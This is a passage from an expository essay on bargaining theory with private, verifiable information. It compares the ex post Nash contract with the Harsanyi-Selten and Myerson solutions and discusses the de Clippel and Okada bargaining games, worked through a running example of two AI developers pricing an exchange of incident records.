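Under the ex post Nash contract, B's payment depends on A's record, which B can't see. If B's record is about short tasks, B gets $4M or $3M with equal probability. Its expected utility is (√4 + √3)/2 = 1.866, the same as from a certain payment of 1.866² = $3.482M. The average payment is $3.5M, so the risk costs B about $18,000. If B's record is about long-running agents, B gets $4M or $5M with equal probability. Its expected utility is (√4 + √5)/2 = 2.118, the same as from a certain payment of $4.486M. The average payment is $4.5M, so the risk costs B about $14,000.

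A is risk neutral and could take over the gamble at no cost to itself. Suppose A pays B a flat $3.49M for a record about short tasks and a flat $4.49M for one about long-running agents, whatever A's own record turns out to be. The contract becomes:

| | B's record: short tasks | B's record: long-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A's record: general** | 8.51, 3.49 | 7.51, 4.49 |
| **A's record: specialised** | 5.51, 3.49 | 10.51, 4.49 |

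A's expected payoff is now (8.51 + 7.51)/2 = $8.01M with a general record and (5.51 + 10.51)/2 = $8.01M with a specialised one. All four types do better than before:

| Type | Ex post Nash contract | Flat payments |
|---|---|---|
| A, general record | $8.00M | $8.01M |
| A, specialised record | $8.00M | $8.01M |
| B, short tasks | worth $3.482M | $3.49M |
| B, long-running agents | worth $4.486M | $4.49M |

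No further improvement is possible. The total averages $12M, so any contract that leaves both types of A with at least $8.01M pays B at most $3.99M on average. To keep both types of B at least as well off, the contract must pay one type at least $3.49M on average and the other at least $4.49M, and more if the payments vary. Those two minimums average $3.99M, so nothing is left over to make anyone better off.

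Once the records are open, however, one side will always prefer the ex post Nash contract. If A's record is general and B's is about short tasks, B gets $3.49M instead of $4M. If A's is specialised and B's is about short tasks, A gets $5.51M instead of $6M. The improvement therefore depends on both sides being bound by what they signed. Flat payments make the contract easier to administer, because an examiner has to classify only B's record to know what A owes. A must still hand over its own record for the exchange to produce anything.

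The terms also depend on how early the parties sign. Before reading its own record, B faces another gamble, between $3.49M and $4.49M. At that point it would accept a flat $3.98M whichever record it has, and A's average would rise to $8.02M. But if B has already found records of long-running agents in its files, it won't give up $4.49M for $3.98M. Two developers who sign a sharing agreement before they have any incidents to report can therefore insure each other against risks that they can no longer share once they have read their files.

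### How common the waste is

In this example, B's gamble costs only about $16,000 on average, or 0.13% of the average total of $12M. The cost rises steeply with the size of the gamble. If the totals for a specialised record were $3M and $21M instead of $9M and $15M, B's payments would be $1M and $7M, and the cost would be about eleven times larger, at 1.5% of the average total. That is still modest, and two developers might reasonably accept it to keep the rule simple.

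De Clippel and colleagues show that some waste is nevertheless normal. The reason is easiest to see from the money A must give up, per unit of utility, to make B slightly better off. At a payment of y, this amount is 2√y. It is 4 in both states where A's record is general. Where A's record is specialised, it is 3.46 if B's record is about short tasks and 4.47 if it is about long-running agents.

If B's record is about short tasks, the contract could give B one small unit of utility more when A's record is specialised and one less when it is general. B's expected utility stays the same, while a specialised A loses 3.46 of these units and a general A gains 4. If B's record is about long-running agents, the contract could do the reverse. B is again no worse off, a specialised A gains 4.47, and a general A loses 4. Over both changes, a general A ends up where it started and a specialised A gains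 about 1. The gain arises because giving B a unit of utility takes less from a specialised A when B's record is about short tasks than when it is about long-running agents.

No such rearrangement is possible if the two prices on one diagonal of the table have the same product as the two on the other. The ex post Nash contract is interim efficient only if these products are equal, but here they are 17.9 and 13.9. Even if they were equal, changing any one of the four prices would make them unequal.

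The general result applies when both parties have at least two types and the problem is *smooth*, meaning that the boundary of the feasible payoffs has no kinks. If the ex post Nash contract happens to be interim efficient, rescaling one party's utility in a single state makes it inefficient. De Clippel and colleagues therefore call the inefficiency "generic". They also give a version for parties who divide money and whose willingness to gamble a given percentage of their money doesn't depend on how much they have. If one party is more risk averse than the other and the contract happens to be efficient, any change in the money available in one state makes it inefficient.

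If A and B were both risk neutral, or both had square-root utility, each would get half of every total and the ex post Nash contract would waste nothing. Two large developers with similar finances may be close to this case when they bargain over cash. But if A and B bargain over engineering help instead, and an hour of it is worth twice as much to B in one state as in the others, the contract is wasteful even if both are risk neutral.

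## Which efficient terms: the Harsanyi-Selten and Myerson solutions

Flat payments of $3.49M and $4.49M are only one way for A and B to avoid waste. They could instead agree on $1M for a record about short tasks and $8M for one about long-running agents. That contract is also interim efficient, because any change that helped one type would hurt another. Efficiency therefore rules out some bad contracts but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones A and B should sign.

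Nash faced the same difficulty with fully informed parties and dealt with it through axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. As van Damme and Lang point out, this method is powerful because it requires the solutions to different problems to be consistent with each other. An easy problem with an obvious answer can then help to settle a hard one. Economists have extended Nash's solution to private information in two main ways, which give different answers for what B should be paid.

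### Harsanyi and Selten's product

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the earlier extension in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Nash multiplied the payoffs of two parties. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the expected payoffs of all the types, each raised to the power of that type's probability. Their original rule chooses among the payoffs that a particular bargaining game can produce. For verifiable types, de Clippel and colleagues let it choose among all contingent contracts, so that it maximises

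∏ E[xi | ti]^p(ti),

with the product running over every type of both parties.

The exponents keep the terms the same when a type is split in two. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists Harsanyi and Selten's axioms, one of which concerns such splits. Suppose B keeps its record in a red folder half the time and a blue folder the other half. An analyst could count "long, red" and "long, blue" as separate types, but this shouldn't affect the terms. It doesn't, because the split replaces x^(1/2) with x^(1/4) × x^(1/4), which is equal to it.

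In the running example all four exponents are 1/2, and the rule pays B $4M in every state:

| | B's record: short tasks | B's record: long-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A's record: general** | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| **A's record: specialised** | 5, 4 | 11, 4 |

Both types of A expect $8M, and both types of B have a utility of 2, so the product is 8 × 2 = 16. Paying $3.5M for a short record and $4.5M for a long one would leave A's expected payoff unchanged but reduce the product to 15.94.

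B gets the same payment for either record, even though a long one adds $3M more to the expected total. Both types of B value money the same way, and paying either type a dollar costs A the same on average. The extra value of a long record enters the formula only through A's expected payoff, which averages over B's two possible records.

### Myerson's three steps

In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Roger Myerson (1984) instead looks for a contract that is both efficient and equitable once each type's utility is suitably scaled, using scales that come from the contract itself. A contract is interim efficient if each type can be given a positive weight so that the contract maximises the weighted sum of the two payoffs in every state. A's weight may depend on A's record but not on B's, and likewise for B.

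De Clippel and colleagues give a three-step test for whether an efficient contract is a Myerson solution:

1. Find the weights that support the contract.
2. In each state, replace the curved frontier of feasible payoffs with the straight line that those weights define, which touches the curve at the contract. Take the midpoint of the line.
3. Check that every type expects the same utility from the contract as from the midpoints.

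Written as a formula, with w for the weights, the condition is

E[ui | ti] = Σ p(tj | ti) × S(t) / (2wi(ti)),

where j is the other party and S(t) is the largest weighted sum, wA(tA) × vA + wB(tB) × vB, that any payoff pair in U(t) can reach.

In the running example, the contract that passes the test pays B $3.5M for a short record and $4.5M for a long one, whatever A's type. Both types of A have a weight of 1. B's weight is the money A must give up per unit of B's utility. This is 2√y at a payment of $y million, so B's weight is 3.74 for a short record and 4.24 for a long one.

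Take the state where A's record is general and B's is about short tasks. The frontier is the curve a + b² = 12, and the contract is the point where A has 8.5 and B has √3.5, or 1.87. The line through that point is a + 3.74b = 15.5. At one end A gets 15.5 and B gets nothing, and at the other B gets all of it, a utility of 4.14. The midpoint gives A 7.75 and B 2.07. The same calculation for all four states gives these payoffs, with A's in millions of dollars and B's in units of utility:

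| State (A's record, B's record) | Total | Contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, short | $12M | 8.5, 1.87 | 7.75, 2.07 |
| General, long | $12M | 7.5, 2.12 | 8.25, 1.94 |
| Specialised, short | $9M | 5.5, 1.87 | 6.25, 1.67 |
| Specialised, long | $15M | 10.5, 2.12 | 9.75, 2.30 |

An A with a general record gets 0.75 more than the midpoint in one state and 0.75 less in the other, so it expects 8 either way. A specialised A also expects 8 from both columns. A short B averages 1.87 over its two midpoints and a long B averages 2.12, the same as they get from the contract.

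The Harsanyi-Selten contract fails the test. For this contract, both types of B have a weight of 4. The midpoints give a short B an average of 1.81 and a long B an average of 2.19, but the contract gives each of them 2.

There is also a quick way to find B's flat payment, y, from E, the total that B expects given its record. B's utility from the payment is 2√y, and multiplying it by B's weight, √y, gives 2y. The weighted sum on the line averages E + y, and B should get half of it, so 2y = (E + y)/2 and y = E/3. B expects a total of $10.5M with a short record and $13.5M with a long one, so its payment is $3.5M with a short record and $4.5M with a long one.

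In this example, the ex post Nash contract pays B a third of the actual total, the Myerson solution pays a third of the average total given B's record, and the Harsanyi-Selten solution pays a third of the overall average. The shortcut works because A is risk neutral and both of A's types expect the same total.

### Who gains from each rule

A has no reason to care which of these rules applies, since it expects $8M under all of them. B's two types want different rules. The figures for B are the certain payments it would value equally:

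| Type | Ex post Nash | Harsanyi-Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, general record | $8M | $8M | $8M |
| A, specialised record | $8M | $8M | $8M |
| B, short tasks | $3.482M | $4M | $3.5M |
| B, long-running agents | $4.486M | $4M | $4.5M |

B prefers the Harsanyi-Selten terms by $0.5M if its record is short, and the Myerson terms by $0.5M if its record is long. With a long record, B would also prefer the ex post Nash contract, despite its risk, to a flat $4M. Moving from the ex post Nash contract to the Myerson solution makes both types of B slightly better off and does not change A's payoff. Moving from the ex post Nash contract to the Harsanyi-Selten solution leaves B nearly $0.5M worse off if its record is long.

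For sharing incident records, the Myerson solution resembles a price list, while the Harsanyi-Selten solution resembles a flat fee. Under the price list, an examiner classifies B's record, and B gets more money or engineering help if its record is the kind that usually makes the exchange more valuable. B gets nothing extra for happening to meet an A whose record fits well with its own, because what B gets depends only on B's record. A doesn't gain from having a specialised record either, since on average it is worth no more than a general one.

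The gap between the two rules widens as the two possible totals move further apart. If the totals for a specialised record were $3M and $21M instead of $9M and $15M, the Myerson solution would pay B $2.5M or $5.5M. A flat $4M would be impossible, since one of the totals would be only $3M.

If both developers were risk neutral, the Myerson solution would give each type half of the total it expects, which is $6M for either type of A, $5.25M for a short B and $6.75M for a long B. The Harsanyi-Selten solution would give every type $6M. So B's risk aversion isn't the reason that the Myerson solution pays for a useful record while the Harsanyi-Selten solution averages over the types.

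The case for the flat fee is strongest when developers sign before they have any incidents to report, because B can then still insure itself against ending up with a short record. If A and B applied Nash's original rule at that point, they would agree on a flat $4M. Once B knows that it has a long record, accepting the same fee would mean subsidising a short-record type that it knows it isn't.

The flat fee also needs less checking, because it gives B no reason to lie, whereas a short B could collect an extra $1M by lying under the Myerson terms. That holds in this example, but the Harsanyi-Selten rule won't always produce terms that give B no reason to lie.

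### Tossing a coin for control

Myerson's solutions form the smallest set that satisfies three axioms: probability invariance, an extension of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and random dictatorship. Random dictatorship is much more reasonable than its name suggests.

Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* explains it with an object that is worth $10 to a buyer and nothing to its seller. If the seller could dictate the price, and the buyer could only accept or refuse, the seller would ask for $10. A buyer with the same power would offer $0. If each has an equal chance to dictate, the average price is $5, which most people would call an equal split.

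Private information complicates this because a demand can reveal what the dictator knows. In another of Salamanca's examples, the object is worth either $5 or $0 to the seller, depending on its quality, and always $5 more to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is a 2/5 chance that the quality is high, and so values the object at $7 on average. A seller with a poor object would like to charge $7. But if the buyer suspects that only such sellers ask for $7, the buyer will refuse, because a poor object is worth only $5 to them.

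A demand is *safe* if the other party would accept it whatever that party inferred about the dictator. Asking for the buyer's full value, $10 or $5 depending on the quality, is safe. Myerson calls a safe demand a *strong solution* if no other acceptable demand would make some type of the dictator better off without making any type worse off. Under the random dictatorship axiom, if both parties have strong solutions and a coin toss between those solutions is interim efficient, then the coin toss is a solution to the original problem, in which neither party is a dictator.

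A and B both have strong solutions. Whichever one dictates can demand the whole total in every state, because the other is no worse off than under disagreement. A coin toss between those demands is very wasteful, because B gets either everything or nothing. The toss would be worth only about $2.6M to a short B and $3.4M to a long one, and A would expect $6M. All four types would prefer the Myerson contract, so random dictatorship can't settle their problem directly.

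Independence of irrelevant alternatives settles cases that the coin toss alone does not. Salamanca returns to the $10 object and adds a 60% tax on the seller's income above $5. A seller who dictates a price of $10 now keeps $7, so the coin toss gives the seller $3.50 on average and the buyer $5. A simple sale at $5 would give each of them $5. That was the solution without the tax, and it is still available. The tax removed only other options, so the solution should stay the same.

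The straight lines in Myerson's second step play the same role as abolishing the tax. They add imaginary options, such as $15.5M for A in a state where the total is only $12M. With these options, letting a coin toss decide whether A or B dictates the terms produces the midpoints and wastes nothing, so the midpoints are a solution by random dictatorship. The Myerson contract gives every type the same expected utility as the midpoints do, and A and B can reach it without the imaginary options, so it should remain the solution when those options are removed.

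This argument works only with the right imaginary options. Salamanca shows that, with a different enlargement of the taxed problem, the coin toss can lead to an outcome the parties can't reach once the imaginary options are removed. The third step therefore checks the contract against the midpoints.

### Moving numbers between beliefs and payoffs

Probability invariance requires that the solution not depend on how an analyst divides a decision problem between probabilities and payoffs. If the analyst replaces unequal odds with equal ones and rescales the payoffs to match, the terms should stay the same.

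The Harsanyi-Selten rule violates this axiom, and the violation can be large, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose the total is $12M in every state and a long record has probability 0.8. The rule pays B $4M for either record. Now suppose the analyst resets the probabilities to 0.5 each and multiplies A's payoffs by 1.6 when B's record is long and by 0.4 when it is short. The exponents on B's types change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. The rule then pays B $2.5M for a long record and $10M for a short one, although nobody's choices or prospects have changed. The Myerson solution pays B $4M for either record in both versions.

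A supporter of Harsanyi and Selten could reply that an analyst should use the probabilities people really hold and leave the payoffs alone. This is a fair answer if A and B share a prior belief, but if they don't, it is unclear whose probabilities belong in the exponents. For example, A might think that most developers' records concern long-running agents, while B, before opening its files, expected mainly short tasks. A rule that satisfies probability invariance avoids this problem. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that any case with inconsistent beliefs can be converted into an equivalent case with a common prior. Two developers with little evidence about each other's records may well have inconsistent beliefs, so for them this is probably the strongest formal argument for Myerson.

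### What verification simplifies

Myerson designed his solution for parties who can lie about their types, so his scales measure *virtual utility* rather than applying simple weights. Virtual utility exaggerates the difference between a party's true type and any other type that would be tempted to imitate it. For example, if nobody can check the quality of the object, the seller with the high-quality object can ask for $10 only by accepting a 50% chance that the sale falls through. Without that risk, a seller with a poor object would ask for $10 too.

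Once types are verifiable, nobody can imitate anyone else, so the exaggeration disappears and virtual utility is ordinary utility multiplied by a weight. This leaves the three steps above.

De Clippel and Minelli (2002) worked out this version of the theory in *Two-person bargaining with verifiable information*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. They begin with the case where one informed party has all the bargaining power, and characterise Myerson's solution to it both through axioms and as the outcome of a game. They then extend the axioms to two parties who each have some bargaining power, which is the case that matters for A and B. They also use Myerson's approach to refine the core that Robert Wilson proposed for people with private information, and argue that the refinement captures an important aspect of negotiation at the interim stage.

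### How far the case for Myerson goes

De Clippel and colleagues noted in their working paper that more than one contract can be a Myerson solution to the same problem. The online appendix to their published article proves that each type expects the same utility from all of these solutions. Having several solutions would be a serious weakness if their expected payoffs differed, because A and B could still disagree about which one to choose.

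The running example has only one Myerson solution, but it would have many if both developers were risk neutral. For example, they could split every total equally, or A could pay B a flat $5.25M for a short record and $6.75M for a long one. A would expect $6M from either contract, and each type of B would be indifferent between them, so the developers could choose whichever was easier to administer.

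The axioms are easier to question than the arithmetic. Under random dictatorship, what each party could have demanded is a guide to what it deserves, and a B with a long record could have demanded more than a B with a short one. Someone who thinks a developer shouldn't profit from happening to have the more useful kind of failure on file will find this unattractive. They might prefer the flat fee, but would have to persuade a B that already knows it has a long record to accept it. Both solutions also inherit Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which some bargaining theorists reject. Treutlein reviews the best-known alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which the most each party could get affects the outcome.

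An equal chance to dictate also assumes equal bargaining ability, which Salamanca describes as being able to argue persuasively in the negotiation. A large developer with experienced lawyers may be better at this. De Clippel and colleagues allow for unequal ability by changing only the second step, so that each party gets a chosen share of the line instead of half. If A's share is two thirds, B's payment in the running example falls from a third of its expected total to a fifth. A short B gets $2.1M, a long B gets $2.7M, and A expects $9.6M. The more useful record still earns more, but the theory doesn't determine what A's share should be.

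The two-party solution also doesn't determine what to pay the examiner, without whom the price list wouldn't work. Salamanca discusses an example by de Clippel in which a seller owns something worth either $30 or $90 to a buyer, and a broker can verify which. The buyer and seller would expect total gains of $75 from the agreement they would reach alone, and $78 with the broker's help. Myerson's related solution for three or more parties gives the extra $3 to the seller and nothing to the broker. Salamanca's solution, which agrees with Myerson's for two parties, gives the broker $1. If Salamanca's division is fairer, A and B should count the examiner as a third party and expect to give the examiner some of the gains from verification.

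## The negotiation itself, and what happens as frictions vanish

Myerson's axioms describe a reasonable agreement, but they don't explain why two self-interested developers would reach it. In 1953, Nash began a line of research into bargaining procedures that lead the parties to an axiomatic solution when each does what is best for itself. De Clippel and colleagues extend that research to private information that becomes verifiable. Their game is simple, but its outcome depends on what each side infers from an offer it didn't expect.

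### Offers, then yielding or insisting

The game has two stages. A and B first propose complete contingent contracts to each other at the same moment. Each then reads the other's proposal and privately decides whether to *yield*, which means being willing to accept the other side's terms, or to *insist* on its own. If A's proposal is x and B's is y, the outcomes are:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
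| **A insists** | No agreement, 0 for both | x, with payoffs multiplied by δ |
| **A yields** | y, with payoffs multiplied by δ | x or y, with equal probability |

The factor δ is the probability that the talks survive when one side insists and the other yields. If δ is 0.9, a developer that insists takes a 10% risk of getting nothing. The friction is 1 − δ. A smaller friction makes it less likely that one side's stubbornness will cause the talks to fail, but both developers still get zero if they do.

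The same payoffs also arise in some less confrontational settings. In Robert Evans's 2003 version, each proposal has a small probability ε of getting lost, and each party must decide whether to accept the other's proposal without knowing whether its own arrived. If both accept, they reach a deal unless both proposals get lost. If only A accepts, they reach a deal only if B's proposal arrives. After rescaling, this is the game above with δ = 1/(1 + ε), so a 10% chance of losing a proposal corresponds to a δ of about 0.91. In another version, each acceptance takes a random time to register, and a deal that only one side has accepted tends to come later.

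### How friction limits what each side demands

Suppose both records are already open and the total is $12M. A has demanded an amount xA for itself, and B's proposal would give it yA. If A expects B to yield, A gets δxA by insisting and (xA + yA)/2 by yielding. It therefore yields if

yA ≥ γxA, where γ = 2δ − 1.

If A expects B to insist, A gets nothing by insisting too, so it yields to any positive offer. B's offer is therefore *safe* if it gives A more than zero and more than γ times A's own demand, because A will then yield no matter what it expects B to do. When δ is 0.9, γ is 0.8, so a safe offer must exceed 80% of A's demand. When δ is 0.99, it must exceed 98%.

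With open records, there is only one equilibrium in which both sides make definite demands, and in it each side asks for as much as it safely can. B's proposal leaves A with γ times what A demands, and A's proposal leaves B with γ times the utility that B demands. Since B's utility is the square root of its money, B asks for

M / (1 + γ + γ²),

and A offers it γ² times that amount. For a total of $12M and a δ of 0.9, B asks for $4.92M and A offers $3.15M. At a δ of 0.99, B asks for $4.08M and A offers $3.92M. The two figures close in on $4M, which is B's share in the Nash bargaining solution.

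Both proposals give the same product of the two payoffs, γ times A's demand times B's demand, so they lie on either side of the Nash solution, the split with the highest product. As the friction shrinks, both proposals move towards that split.

Both sides yield in this equilibrium, so the talks never break down. Friction matters only because of what would happen if one side insisted. If δ is one half or less, insisting is so risky that any positive offer is safe. Each side can then demand everything, both yield, and chance decides whose demand takes effect. This is the coin toss for control in Myerson's random dictatorship axiom. As friction falls, each side has to moderate its demand.

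### Proposals when the records are private

When the records are private, a proposal can also reveal something about the proposer's record. De Clippel and colleagues concentrate on *conciliatory equilibria*, in which both sides make definite proposals and then yield. But private information also allows equilibria in which some types insist rather than yield. The theorems therefore describe successful negotiations without establishing that negotiations will succeed.

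It is enough to study cases where every type of a developer makes the same proposal. Suppose A would propose one contract if its record were general and another if it were specialised. Both types could instead propose a combined contract, with the first contract's terms if A's record is general and the second's if it is specialised. The outcome would be the same in every state, and A's proposal would reveal nothing about its record. Myerson had already used this idea, the *inscrutability principle*, for negotiations in which one informed party has all the power.

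A pair of proposals x and y can then form a conciliatory equilibrium exactly when every type of both developers meets two conditions. For B they are

E[xB | tB] ≥ γ E[yB | tB] and E[yB | tB] ≥ E[sB | tB],

where sB is the most that B could get in each state while leaving A with γ times A's own demand. The condition on the left makes B willing to yield to A's proposal. The one on the right says that B's proposal gives it at least as much as its best safe demand would. Otherwise B would switch to the safe demand.

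Safe demands make these predictions much sharper than usual. When both sides have private information, a party can often be deterred from making almost any proposal, because the other side might take it as a sign that the party is the worst possible type. Economists can then justify a very wide range of outcomes. Here B can protect itself from A's suspicions about B's record by writing a contract that A would accept in every state.

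The conditions have a simple solution when both parties are risk neutral and neither record is informative about the other. Each type demands a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the total it expects, which is 55.6% at a δ of 0.9 and 50.5% at a δ of 0.99. If B has a long record, it expects a total of $13.5M. At a δ of 0.9, it demands $7.5M on average, and A's proposal gives it $6M. At a δ of 0.99, the figures are $6.82M and $6.68M. In both cases B expects $6.75M, half the expected total. The conditions determine only what each type expects on average, so A and B could still divide the money between states in many ways.

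### Zero friction and vanishing friction

Setting the friction to zero gives no useful prediction of what A and B will agree on. De Clippel and colleagues note that if δ is exactly 1, any ex post efficient contract is an equilibrium. A could demand $11M out of every $12M and refuse anything less, because it would lose nothing by insisting.

Suppose the friction is 1% and, for simplicity, both developers are risk neutral and the records are open. A will accept 2% less than its $11M rather than risk insisting on the full amount. This $220,000 concession would raise B's share from $1M to $1.22M. B can therefore safely demand about $1.22M, and it won't yield unless A offers at least 98% of that, or $1.196M. A's offer of $1M is too low, so the proposed split is not an equilibrium. A 2% concession by one side is worth about 2% to the other only when their shares are nearly equal. The same reasoning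 applies to any friction above zero, even 0.01%.

For this reason, the theory concerns the limits of equilibrium contracts over a sequence of games in which δ approaches 1. When the records are private, there can be more than one limit. The ex post Nash contract is always a possible limit, because A and B can write the open-record proposals into their contracts state by state. At least one sequence of equilibria also always has an interim efficient limit. In smooth problems, any interim efficient limit that gives both parties something in every state is a Myerson solution.

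The link to Myerson comes from the safe demands. When friction is small, B's best safe demand takes a fraction 1 − γ of A's payoff in each state and converts it into utility for B at the contract's built-in exchange rate. B's own proposal must be worth at least this much to B. But it can exceed what A offers B by only about the same fraction, 1 − γ, since B would otherwise refuse to yield. The fraction cancels, so B's expected payoff must be at least as large as A's when both are measured in B's units. The same must hold for A in A's units. If the contract is efficient, a single set of weights covers all the states, and both requirements can hold only if each type gets exactly half of the weighted total, which is Myerson's midpoint condition.

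Harsanyi and Selten's flat fee fails this requirement. Suppose δ is 0.99 and A proposes to pay B $4M in every state. If B has a long record, it gets a utility of 2 from this, so it will yield only if its own demand is worth at most 2/0.98, or 2.041. But B could safely leave A with 98% of the $8M or $11M that A wants, and keep $4.16M or $4.22M, which is worth 2.047 to B on average. B's demand can't be worth both at least 2.047 and at most 2.041, so A's proposal can't be part of a conciliatory equilibrium.

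Myerson's terms pass the same test. If A offers $4.5M for a long record, B's demand can be worth up to 2.165, and its best safe demand is worth 2.163. So if A tried to pay every B the same fee, a B with a long record could safely hold out for more.

### Where the efficient-limit result can fail

The result depends on two conditions. The first is that the frontier is smooth, so each point on it has a single rate at which one party's payoff can be traded for the other's. At a kink there are many such rates, and the argument about safe demands no longer determines the split. The second is that, at the boundary where one party gets nothing in some state, giving that party a little does not reduce the other's payoff too much. De Clippel and colleagues report that simple counterexamples exist if either condition is dropped.

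The running example meets the boundary condition. With square-root utility, the condition holds if, for each of A's two records, the larger possible total is less than twice the smaller one. The totals of $9M and $15M for a specialised record satisfy this, but the totals of $3M and $21M, used earlier to illustrate a larger gamble for B, do not. With those totals, an efficient limit that gives both parties something in every state is still a Myerson solution, but the theorem no longer excludes an efficient limit that leaves A with nothing when the total is $3M.

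### What A should infer from an unexpected offer

These results leave a puzzle about the ex post Nash contract. Every type of both developers would prefer flat payments of $3.49M for a short record and $4.49M for a long one, and yet the wasteful contract can survive as the friction vanishes. To see how, suppose that the friction is tiny and that A expects both sides to propose something very close to the ex post Nash contract. B proposes the flat payments instead. A's possible payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

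| | If B's record is short | If B's record is long |
|---|---|---|
| **General A, ex post Nash contract** | 8 | 8 |
| **General A, B's flat payments** | 8.51 | 7.51 |
| **Specialised A, ex post Nash contract** | 6 | 10 |
| **Specialised A, B's flat payments** | 5.51 | 10.51 |

Let q be the probability that A now gives to a short record. A general A prefers to insist only if

8.51q + 7.51(1 − q) < 8,

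which means that q is below 0.49. A specialised A gains 0.51 if B's record is long and loses 0.49 if it is short, so it prefers to insist only if q is above 0.51. If A kept its original belief of one half, both of its types would yield.

B will therefore avoid this offer only if A's two types react to it in opposite ways. A general A has to suspect that B's record is long, while a specialised A has to suspect that it is short. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the usual definition of equilibrium for games like this, allows both suspicions because it doesn't restrict what players believe after a move nobody expected.

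But one offer doesn't seem to justify both beliefs. B doesn't know which type of A it is facing, so its offer can't be a response to A's record. A also can't learn anything about B's record from its own, since the two are independent. Both types of A therefore see the same offer with the same information about B, and they should draw the same conclusion. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole call this principle *no signaling what you don't know*. If the types are not independent, the analyst first makes them independent by rescaling the payoffs, then applies the principle.

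If A's beliefs follow the principle, some type of B gains from making the offer. When q is below 0.49, a general A insists but a specialised A yields. This benefits a B with a short record, which now has an even chance of getting $3.49M from a specialised A instead of about $3M. When q is above 0.51, only a general A yields, and a B with a long record has an even chance of getting $4.49M instead of about $4M. Between those values, both types of A yield and both types of B do better on average. If one type of A insists, B loses almost nothing, because A's terms are very close to those B expected.

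In the running example, this argument matters only when the friction is extremely small. When the friction is 1%, each side's equilibrium demand is about 1% better for that side than the limiting contract, while the flat payments improve on that contract by much less. If A keeps its even odds and yields, the offer tempts a B with a short record only when the friction is below roughly 0.1%. A larger gamble for B would raise this threshold. For two developers with little insurance at stake, the difference between small and vanishing friction could therefore matter in practice.

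De Clippel and colleagues prove the general result for smooth problems where each party has two types, which covers A and B. With more types, they need a stronger boundary condition, under which a party that has nothing can be given a first small amount without making the other worse off. Under these conditions, consistent beliefs rule out every inefficient limit. Together with the earlier result, this means the limits must be Myerson solutions.

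The 2019 working paper proved that such equilibria exist when each party has two types, but left larger problems open. The online appendix to the published article proves existence for any finite number of types in smooth problems, provided that δ is high enough and that the boundary condition and one further technical condition hold. In the proof, each side proposes what it would if it had all the bargaining power but had to leave the other side with γ times that side's own demand.

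### Okada's case for the ex post Nash contract

Okada's *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Theory with Incomplete Information* (2013; journal version 2016) also studies contingent contracts and verifiable types, but reaches the opposite conclusion about the outcome of bargaining. In one of its examples, an arms treaty requires each country to destroy a percentage of its missiles. Neither country knows the size of the other's stockpile during the talks, but inspectors can count the missiles before the treaty takes effect.

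In Okada's game, a randomly chosen party proposes a contract, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the talks break down with a small probability; otherwise, they continue with another random choice of proposer. As the probability of a breakdown falls towards zero, there is an equilibrium in which the parties agree at once and the terms approach the ex post Nash contract.

Okada shows how much waste this can involve with an example in which two people divide a dollar and one of them must give half of his share to a third party. Who has to pay depends on both people's private information, so neither knows in advance. Under the ex post Nash contract, each receives 50 cents before the payment. The one who pays keeps 25 cents and the other keeps 50, so each expects 37.5 cents. If they instead gave the whole dollar to the person who doesn't have to pay, each would expect 50 cents.

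In Okada's equilibrium, they still don't agree to the better contract. When one person proposes it, the responder considers which type of proposer would get the dollar, given his own type. He concludes that he must be facing that type and would get nothing, so he refuses. A responder of the other type draws the opposite conclusion about the proposer's type and also refuses.

A would reason similarly about B's flat payments. A general A would notice that only a B with a long record prefers them to the ex post Nash contract, since it would get $4.49M instead of $4M. A specialised A would notice that only a B with a short record prefers them, since it would get $3.49M instead of $3M. The general A would therefore believe that B's record is long, and the specialised A that it is short, which gives each a reason to refuse. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen's consistency requirement excludes these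 opposite beliefs.

### The assumptions behind Okada's result

Okada also proves that the ex post Nash contract is the only possible limit, but this stronger result needs three assumptions. One is *stationarity*, which means proposals and responses don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. De Clippel and colleagues object that a party might reasonably change its demands as it learns more, for example about how profitable a joint project will be. Okada defends stationary strategies as the simplest ones for people to coordinate on. He adds that evidence is needed, especially from experiments, to know whether real bargainers use them.

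Under the next assumption, *independence of irrelevant types*, a party's response to a proposal depends only on the terms that could apply to its actual type. If A's record were general, A would ignore whatever B had offered for a specialised one. De Clippel and colleagues point out that those terms could still be informative, because B wrote them without knowing that they were irrelevant. If they were attractive to B only when its own record was long, A could take them as a sign that B's record was long.

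The assumption does remove some strange outcomes. In another of Okada's examples, one party chooses between two contracts and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. One contract is at least as good as the other for every type of both parties, yet in one equilibrium the proposer offers the worse one, and one type of responder rejects it. The proposer avoids the better contract because another type of responder would take it as bad news and reject it, even though both contracts give that type the same terms. Okada also notes that the assumption does not restrict beliefs in the equilibrium that leads to the ex post Nash contract. In every state, the responder gets exactly what it would expect from waiting, so it is indifferent whatever it believes.

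The remaining assumption, *self-selection*, is the rule of inference that leads both types of A to refuse the flat payments. It seems the hardest of the three to defend, because Okada's A reasons as though B already knew A's record. When B makes its offer, it doesn't know the record and can judge the contract only by its average. By that measure, the flat payments are better for both types of B, so an A that understood B's position would see that either type might have made the offer. It would still consider the two types equally likely, and would accept.

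Real negotiators might have this suspicion even if it is hard to justify. Okada concludes from it that parties can't insure each other against risks that come only from their private information. An insurance contract should instead depend on risks common to both. For instance, two developers could share the cost of an outside event that neither knew more about than the other, even if they could not agree on flat payments for their records.

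The dispute has little effect on B's expected payment in the running example, since the ex post Nash contract and the Myerson solution pay each type of B the same on average. Both results are also evidence against a flat fee of $4M. The larger practical difference is that an examiner would have to classify both developers' records, not only B's, to calculate the payment under Okada's terms.

### Where bargaining power comes from

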